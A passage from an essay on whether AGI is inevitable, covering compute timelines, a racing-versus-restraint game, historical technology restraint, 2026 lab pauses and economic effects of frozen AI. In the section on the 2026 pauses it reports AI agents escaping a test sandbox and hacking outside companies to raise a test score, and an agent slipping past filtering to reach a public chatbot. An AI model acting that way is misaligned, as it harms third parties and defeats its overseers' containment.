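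Barnett and colleagues use GPT-4 as their example from AI. They infer from NVIDIA's revenue that enough compute to train a model of that level first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The two-year gap suggests that developers quickly use whatever compute they can get. But the date also depends on the method, because some methods need much more compute than others. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM needs about 350 times as much compute as a transformer to match it at the scale of a typical notable model of 2023. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a 350-fold increase takes a little over three and a half years. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so without transformers the wait for the largest models would have been longer.

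On these numbers, AI would have reached the same abilities several years later without the transformer. That is much closer to the determinists' view than to that of Drago, who thinks a few choices brought general intelligence forward by decades. But the calculation assumes that spending would have grown just as fast without the transformer. Drago points out that OpenAI began as a non-profit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and that the investment boom followed the release of ChatGPT, which most people at the company didn't expect to succeed. Worse models would have attracted less money for compute, so the delay could have been considerably longer than calculated.

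## Whether companies and governments can stop or delay it

Even if inventors would otherwise reach AGI by one route or another, companies could stop working on it, and governments could make them stop. The usual reply is "if we don't build it, others will". That is a claim about rivals rather than technology, and whether it justifies building AGI depends on what the rivals want and what they can find out about each other.

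### The race as a game

Suppose two rival companies or countries each choose whether to race towards AGI or hold back. Each gets 4 points for racing alone and winning, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 1 for holding back while the other wins. The first row of the table shows these scores.

In the second row, if anyone races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 20 points, so every outcome that involves racing is worth 2 points less. In the third row, a second racer doubles the chance of disaster to 20%.

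| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Any racing brings a 10% chance of disaster | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| A second racer doubles that chance | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

In the first row, each side scores one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does. Both sides therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the AI companies' position.

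In the second row, each side does best by doing what the other does. If the chance that the rival holds back is q, holding back is worth 3q − (1 − q) points on average and racing is worth 2q, so holding back is better when q is above one half. Two sides that both prefer that both hold back can still end up racing if each thinks the other is less than 50% likely to hold back.

In the third row, holding back is better whatever the rival does. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, considers the extreme case, where the winner's own AI destroys everyone, including the winner. She argues that this contest is a "suicide race" with nothing to win.

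So besides showing that others will build AGI, a company has to believe that joining them adds little danger. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and believes that a careful company can reduce the danger. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company's safety practices attract staff and push competitors to copy them. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which is the danger in the third row.

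Both sides also have to see the danger. A rival that believes the first row will race regardless, and then a side that believes the second row should race too. Not everyone in the industry has the same fears. When OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026).

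Verification can help even without shared fear. Suppose two rivals in the first row agree to hold back, and each will resume racing if it catches the other cheating. A rival that cheats undetected scores 4, but one that is caught early ends up in an ordinary race and scores 2. If the chance of being caught is above one half, cheating scores less on average than the 3 from keeping the agreement. This works only if inspectors discover the cheating before the cheater has a decisive lead.

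Two weapons treaties show the difference. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it but kept a huge secret germ-weapons programme going for about two decades. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles let American and Soviet inspectors check that the other side was destroying its missiles, and the two countries scrapped nearly 2,700. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

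In June 2026 Anthropic pointed to the missile agreements as a loose model for slowing or pausing AI worldwide. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic was making "a genuine call to slow down".

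A month later, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Their situation roughly matches the second row of the table, where people would hold back if their rivals did but can't check whether they are.

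### Four cases of restraint

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have held back from developing technologies more often than we tend to assume. This is plausible partly because a technology nobody built is easy to overlook. But some technologies go unbuilt because they are too difficult or have few customers, rather than because people chose to hold back. The journalist Garrison Lovely cites several cases of restraint in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). Four of them are especially useful because they differ so much in what people stopped and for how long.

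The shortest pause concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including some with genes from tumour viruses. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The moratorium delayed research by some months, and the precautions made later work safer but required more expensive laboratories. Scientists continued to develop the technology, and by 1978 they had used it to make human insulin in bacteria.

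Restraint has been most complete with human cloning. After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and other governments took similar steps. The media scholar Dave Karpf has collected the predictions that *WIRED* magazine published over the next few years. In 1998 Richard Seed, a physicist who planned to clone a person, wrote, "There's no way you can stop science." In February 2001 the magazine announced on its cover that someone would clone a person within 12 months.

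Nearly 30 years after Dolly the sheep was cloned, nobody is known to have cloned a person. Karpf's explanation is that science needs laboratories, equipment, money and a whole team, and members of a rogue team would have risked their careers. The work was forbidden, but it was also hard, since Dolly had taken 277 attempts. Few people wanted a cloned child, so it is difficult to see what valuable work this restraint prevented, though the controversy also delayed some research on embryonic stem cells.

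A related rule against creating gene-edited babies failed once. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. China imprisoned him, but the girls had already been born.

Some countries have restrained their existing nuclear power industries. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, partly because accidents had led to public fear and tighter rules, reactors had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the German phase-out was costing about $12 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power. Meanwhile, France kept getting most of its electricity from reactors, and China built dozens.

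Governments failed to prevent nuclear weapons but limited their spread. Lovely writes that countries abandoned most of the world's roughly three dozen nuclear-weapons programmes, and that the number of warheads has fallen by more than 80% since its peak in 1986. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. He credits deliberate diplomacy, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Limiting the spread has also involved inspections, sanctions and American promises to defend allies, and it may have left some countries less secure. Ukraine, for example, handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded.

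The beginning of the nuclear age also fits the game. Lovely points out that the United States built the bomb in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead, and had no way to check. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who isn't sure anybody would ever have built one if the Americans hadn't done so during the war. That is speculation, and it is hard to believe that every later government would have chosen not to build such a powerful weapon. But the false belief about Germany clearly affected when the bomb was built.

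### Substitutes and slow advantages

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have restrained some technologies, but they think this is easy only when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, or when the technology would take a long time to give anyone an advantage. When a technology brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, they expect that efforts to prevent it will fail.

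Nuclear power fits the first condition, since countries without it can burn coal or gas. Human cloning fits the second, since any advantage would take decades to arrive. The DNA moratorium doesn't test the rule, because the biologists always meant to resume once they knew how to work safely. Another of Grace's examples shows how much harm restraint can do. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban also fits the rule, since a vaccine gives no country a quick lead over its rivals and penicillin is a partial substitute.

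Of the four, only nuclear weapons give a quick and overwhelming advantage. The rule correctly predicts that somebody would build them, but it doesn't explain why most of the countries that started programmes abandoned them. A defender of the rule could say that many of these countries had a substitute in the United States' promise to protect them, but that promise exists only because diplomats negotiated it. Similarly, manufacturers put far more effort into replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer once governments had begun to restrict them. The supply of substitutes therefore depends partly on policy, which makes the rule less of an obstacle than it first appears.

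Barnett and colleagues also list attempts that failed. Catholic monarchs tried to control the printing press. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s, but the restrictions collapsed within five years as encryption software spread online. These are good examples of how designs and software leak. But in each case a government was trying to keep a technology from other people who wanted it, so the failures don't show that an agreement would fail among rivals who all feared the technology and could check on one another.

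The nuclear record offers less hope for preventing AGI than Lovely suggests. Diplomacy left nine nuclear powers where there might have been dozens, which is a great success if the danger grows with the number of countries that have the bomb. But if a single company's AGI could transform the world, cutting the number of builders from 36 to nine would not prevent that. It could still delay it, and it would leave fewer parties to negotiate with.

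### What makes AI easier or harder to restrain

The most capable models need huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few manufacturers make. Those manufacturers depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Lovely suggests that governments could make cloud-computing companies halt training runs that break safety rules. The rules could apply only to developers who can spend more than $100 million on a run, which would leave small companies and universities unaffected.

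The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, has proposed a way to make restraint easier to check. Under *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would verify the figures. In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. A regulator could limit the share used to make AI more capable, and the company could use the freed chips for customers or safety research. The company would lose less than if it had to stop completely, so it might resist less.

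On the other hand, software is far easier to copy than uranium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model without having paid to train it, and some developers publish their weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Researchers have also published most of the basic methods. And everybody now knows that the approach works, which a ban can't undo. Lovely notes that enough compute to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had existed for more than a decade before the company trained it, but people hadn't known whether it was worth doing.

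Falling training costs would weaken any fixed regulatory threshold. Suppose that a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today. If the compute it needs halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for earlier language models, the cost falls below $100 million in a little over two years. After five years it is about $5.5 million, even if chips get no cheaper. If the compute needed instead falls tenfold each year, as Epoch AI guesses, the cost after five years would be $10,000. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the rules would apply to more and more people.

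But restrictions would also slow the fall in costs. Limits on compute can slow progress in methods too, and developers who learn from the leaders' models would have less to learn from.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites that incident and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy.

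The policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety. Some work then resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold, according to *OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese-language article in the business outlet Yicai. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

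The episode is evidence against the strongest version of the competitive argument, that competition prevents any company from slowing down at all. OpenAI paused at a bad time commercially. Liu reports that investors were disappointed by its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. Safety also required ongoing compute, since OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model used about 20% as much as the activity being monitored. But the pause lasted only two weeks, and the model that had helped to cause it was on sale within a month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

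Outsiders also couldn't tell the reason for the pause. Liu mentions online commentators who wondered whether companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that had simply gone badly. A rival deciding whether to slow down faces the same uncertainty. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and called the temporary slowdowns a good first step. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with competitors.

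OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, until it had fixed the gap and tested its defences by attacking them, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the containment and monitoring the company now uses.

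On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and *alignment* (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects.

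### How much time a pause buys

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the run that starts in January should be better than one that started in November.

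Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks is a large part of one company's lead over its nearest rival but hardly changes when the first dangerous system arrives, especially if the rivals don't wait.

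Anthropic has also agreed to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which would slow the loop in which AI improves AI. Lifland estimated the effect on two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

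| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The wait applies to each new generation of models, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. But it is less than the sum of the waits because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For a longer delay, Larsen and Dean propose limiting research on more capable AI to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027. They estimate that this would postpone an intelligence explosion by about a year.

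These estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. The model also assumes that automated research will greatly speed up AI progress. If the returns to research turn out to be low, dangerous systems would arrive later anyway.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about what to do with so little time. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would have the United States pause as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined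 to race. This is the strategy that makes sense in the second row of the table, and it depends on whether China's leaders see the danger too.

### What governments and voters did

The American position changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he raised competition with China, telling reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

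Amodei notes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommends letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might reduce misunderstandings, but it wouldn't let either country check whether the other had stopped a training run.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 would restrict sending AI technologies abroad, not developing them at home. AsiaOne reported that they cover 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, and exempt technology that is already public. The controls are more like Britain's ban on exporting machinery than a joint agreement to hold back. They could slow the spread of AI to other countries without slowing China's own progress.

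American voters directly opposed the data centres that AI depends on. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire. Opponents mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A company that can't build in one county can try another, so scattered votes are more likely to raise costs and cause delays than to stop development. But if such votes spread, they would restrict data centres, which are the part of AI that is hardest to hide or copy.

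Anyone who tried to stop AI development altogether would also face large economic interests. In July, Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI, so a sudden stop would be expensive for millions of shareholders.

### Delay, redirection and lasting prevention

Delay is the easiest of the three to achieve, and even people who call AGI inevitable, such as Barnett and colleagues, accept that it can be delayed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but proposes delaying it until 2040. Lovely, who disputes that AGI is inevitable, concedes that nobody can know whether people will build it over many millennia, but argues that it matters a great deal whether they do so in five years, 20 or 100. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long a delay could last and whether it would do more good than harm.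 Barnett and colleagues think it wouldn't, because it would also postpone medical cures and greater wealth.

Redirection means speeding up some technologies relative to others, which writers on AI call *differential technological development*. In *The choice before us* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes hard global limits that would keep AI's general ability at about human level. Developers could still build powerful tools for medicine, research and ordinary products. Karpf notes that biomedical research moved towards gene editing and gene therapy instead of human cloning, which offers some encouragement for redirecting AI.

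Barnett and colleagues reply that full automation will outcompete tools. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any people. This is a good argument that companies will want full automation, but governments could still ban it, as they ban some other profitable activities. Enforcing such a ban seems to me a more serious difficulty than the economic one. The same model can answer a doctor's question or work as an agent for days, depending on the software around it. A rule that permits tools but forbids agents therefore has to control how people use a model, which is harder to check than whether a data centre exists.

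Lasting prevention would require all of this to work indefinitely, even as costs fall and governments change. None of the four cases comes close to that. The ban on human cloning has held for about 30 years, but there has been little demand for human cloning. Bostrom's completion conjecture implies that a similar ban on AGI would eventually fail if other research continued, but it gives no timeframe. A ban that lasted 60 years would be much the same as a permanent one for someone who is 40 today.

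## Whether the world is transformed even without human-level AI

A ban on better AI, even one that never failed, would leave the existing systems in use. So suppose that nobody ever builds a model better than those of December 2026. Companies can still put these models into new products, connect them to more tools and run them on cheaper chips, and people can still learn to use them. AI might then transform the world without any further progress towards AGI. (Readers who agree with Chen and colleagues that AI had already reached human level by February 2026 can take this as a question about how much that level of AI changes.)

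### What would still change after a freeze

Adoption would come first, because many people use AI but not for much of their work. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to a survey that the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank. Use has grown a lot since then, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) still find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. If people got twice as much done in 3.5% of their hours, total output would rise by 3.5%, so most of the possible gain would remain when the freeze began.

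The second step, redesigning the work, is harder. Suppose an insurance company takes 20 days to settle a claim. An employee works on the claim for two hours, and the rest of the time is spent waiting for documents, approvals and other departments. If AI writes the employee's report in a minute, the customer still waits almost 20 days. To settle claims much faster, the company has to let the software settle small ones by itself, which means changing who approves payments and who is responsible for mistakes.

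Redesign also needs other investment. The insurer has to put its records into a form the software can use and retrain its staff, and somebody has to build the data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that American AI data centres and their power supply will require about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. That is 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railways or electrification took at their height. A freeze would make some of this spending unnecessary, since developers would no longer need to train better models, but serving more users would still require more chips.

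Regulation can also slow change. AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain that people who point this out usually don't go on to ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for example by accepting some tests on computer simulations. Such reforms don't require better AI, but they can take a very long time. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the delay in replacing it has been very expensive.

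If AI eventually doubles what people produce in 40% of their working hours and changes nothing in the rest, output rises by 40%. If that takes 40 years, AI adds a little over 0.8 percentage points a year to economic growth, which then returns to its old rate. The economist Tyler Cowen expects a smaller effect, even without assuming a freeze. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports his view that, because of human bottlenecks, AI will raise growth only from about 2% a year to 2.5%. After 40 years, that would make the economy 22% larger than it would otherwise be.

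The Industrial Revolution eventually raised average incomes in Britain more than tenfold, so neither figure is on that scale. But both would be easy to underrate at first. British income per person grew by less than 1% a year in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, and an economist in 1800 could easily have missed that a transformation was under way.

Research could make the gain more than a one-off. The frozen models could keep proving theorems and suggesting experiments, and cheaper chips would let companies run more copies of them every year. This seems the most likely way for today's AI to produce a transformed world. It would depend on how much new technology comes from work these models can do, and on how quickly people can test and build the results.

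### How electricity spread

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. At that time, one big steam engine in a typical factory turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories.

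The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still worked. Electric motors supplied more than half of factory power by about 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew exceptionally fast in the decade that followed, some 40 years after Edison's station opened. Cowen also estimates that the United States took about 40 years to distribute electricity well. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an article in the IMF's magazine (2025), found that the gains from steam also came late, only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's first commercial engines.

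Factories' slow switch to electricity is good evidence that redesigning workplaces around a technology can take longer than inventing it. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a technology stops improving, because electricity kept improving while factory owners hesitated. Engineers developed alternating current and steam turbines, and power became far cheaper. If the technology had stopped improving in 1882, many of those factories might never have switched.

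There are also reasons to expect AI to spread faster. It doesn't need new wiring to reach a building, and it can write much of the software that connects it to a company's records. That would shorten the technical part of the redesign, but it would do less to speed up negotiations among managers over which department gives up its approval step.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow transformation. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades and with people in control of it.

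"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI changes society into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or company decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread that requires new habits, organisations and laws. Each stage has its own limits on its speed, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up diffusion. The newsletter of the same name gave an example in September 2025. OpenAI had given ChatGPT users access to models that reason at length before answering, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

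They also argue that AI often speeds up steps that weren't holding anyone back, because earlier software had already made those steps fast. In a lawsuit, faster work may not help the client either, because if both sides can write twice as many documents, each has twice as many to answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position on AI that improves itself. In 2025 they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI could do this, because the important limits lie outside the AI system, though they acknowledged in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 the main claim included this exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) writes that the framework is correct unless a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs, though he still denies that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.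 In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, STABL, that will measure self-improvement and the obstacles to AI's spread. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers about AI, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

A freeze would remove that exception, so their framework should work best under one. They would then say that the world will eventually be transformed even without human-level AI. But "eventually" makes the claim hard to test. When asked about 2027, they said it would look much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think too much depends on what people and institutions decide. That is consistent with their rejection of technological determinism, but a critic may have to wait decades to prove them wrong.

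### The case for much faster change

Those who expect very fast growth think electricity is the wrong comparison. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out that electric lights don't create a self-sustaining loop, because people stop buying more once every home has them. A "digital worker" that could take on open-ended projects would create one, by earning money to buy chips that run more digital workers.

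Robots would extend the loop to physical work. Today, doubling the number of factories doesn't double output, because there aren't twice as many people to work in them. If factories can make robot workers too, doubling both should roughly double output, and the extra output can go into the next doubling. The article cites a model by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each raise economic growth to 30% a year. At that rate, the economy would double in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

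The article also answers the electrification story by arguing that a company has to reorganise itself around a new tool but could give a digital worker an existing job, much as it would a new employee. The insurer in the earlier example could replace every person who handles a claim, one at a time, without changing the procedure.

But this argument is about AI that doesn't exist yet. The article assumes that AI keeps improving and accepts that if AI stops improving, the economy could carry on much as before. So the two sides disagree less about that scenario than their rhetoric suggests. They mainly disagree about whether a future AI could take over whole jobs, including the job of redesigning the company.

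### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who studies technology and work, doubts that even a very intelligent machine could simply take over a job. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?* he argues that much useful knowledge is tacit, meaning people have it but can't write it down, or is held in an organisation's routines rather than by any one person. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to Henry Ford's factories because they couldn't learn from blueprints how the work fitted together. Toyota's rivals also found its production system hard to copy, although Toyota had made no great secret of it.

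Both examples also show that tacit knowledge can spread, so the need for it seems more likely to cause a long delay than to be a permanent barrier. Mass production did spread through Europe. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a failed General Motors plant in California with Toyota's methods and many of the plant's former workers, and it soon built cars about as well as Toyota's plants in Japan. General Motors then needed many more years to bring those methods to its other factories.

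An obvious shortcut is to record people at work and train AI on the recordings. Frey objects that workers may not cooperate and that European privacy law would forbid much of the surveillance. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models what happens if companies collect the data anyway. In the model, performing a task produces data that make machines better at it. Machines take over a task when they become cheaper than the people whose work helped train them.

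Automation in the model can be quick at first but takes very long to finish, because the share of tasks left to people falls as a power law. In a simple case, if that share is 50% after 10 years, it is 25% after 20, 12.5% after 40 and 6% after 80, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before. People keep the remaining tasks because they do them more cheaply, even where machines could do them. This fits Frey's view fairly well. But when Farboodi and colleagues let the economy reinvest its output in more machines, growth still becomes explosive despite the long tail of human work, while wages stagnate. The freeze would stop this process early, since it rules out training better models on the new data.

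### What researchers have measured so far

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so there are now four years of evidence about generative AI. The effect on GDP is easiest to see in construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one in which investment in data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. Spending above that trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that 75% of it went on imports, which don't count towards American GDP. The estimated effect rises to about 0.6% when it includes extra spending by shareholders, whose shares rose in value during the boom.

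Furman stresses that this is one of several possible models. More importantly here, his figures leave out any productivity gains from using AI. He thinks such gains have begun but calls them "debatable and not large". The 0.6% therefore measures the effect of companies spending heavily to prepare for a transformation. If the boom ended and the gains in AI share prices vanished, most of that effect would reverse.

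Carollo and colleagues reviewed the evidence available by about June 2026 and likewise found only small effects on productivity. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. They found some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and they expect most of the change to come later.

The job figures are more striking and harder to interpret. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to companies not hiring rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. But the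 gap also reflects everything else that has changed since the trend began, such as higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology. The fall also started only five months after ChatGPT appeared, which is very early for AI to have caused it.

The link with AI is more direct for call centres, because chatbots answer the same questions as the staff. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, though this doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. But in the Philippines, a centre of the industry,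 contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, their industry association told *The Straits Times*.

AI's results in mathematics and medicine are far more impressive than its effects on the economy. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, but the proof hasn't changed how engineers design aircraft. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October, its diagnostic system was right in 83% of very hard cases from a medical journal, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Both the system and the doctors asked questions and ordered tests, but the patients were simulated, so the study didn't test whether people live longer when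 a hospital uses the system.

None of these findings meets the definition of a transformed world. Mathematics is the profession that comes closest, but few people prove theorems for a living. The missing white-collar jobs amount to about 1% of American employment, even if AI is responsible for all of them. For comparison, Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s, and power looms had reduced their number to about 40,000 by 1850.

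AI's small effects after four years are weak evidence about its effects over the next forty. In 1886, four years after Edison's power station opened, electric motors had barely raised factory productivity. oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a slow start also doesn't show that AI will follow electricity's path, because a technology unlike any before it could start slowly too. The small effects are mainly evidence against the prediction that AI at its present level would transform the economy within a year or two.

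### Whether AI replaces workers or assists them

Barnett and colleagues expect that if AI transforms the economy, it will do so mostly by replacing workers rather than by making them more productive. Their example is room-cleaning robots. A cleaner who needs half an hour per room can clean 16 rooms in an eight-hour day, or 32 with a vacuum cleaner that halves the time, but a company that uses robots can always buy more of them. They say the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

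The example shows that replacement scales better, but not that it is cheaper. A hotel with 32 rooms will keep its cleaner if the robot costs more. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will mostly assist people in the short run, because its abilities are still limited. In the frozen world those limits remain, so AI continues mostly to assist people, except in jobs that today's systems can already do alone.

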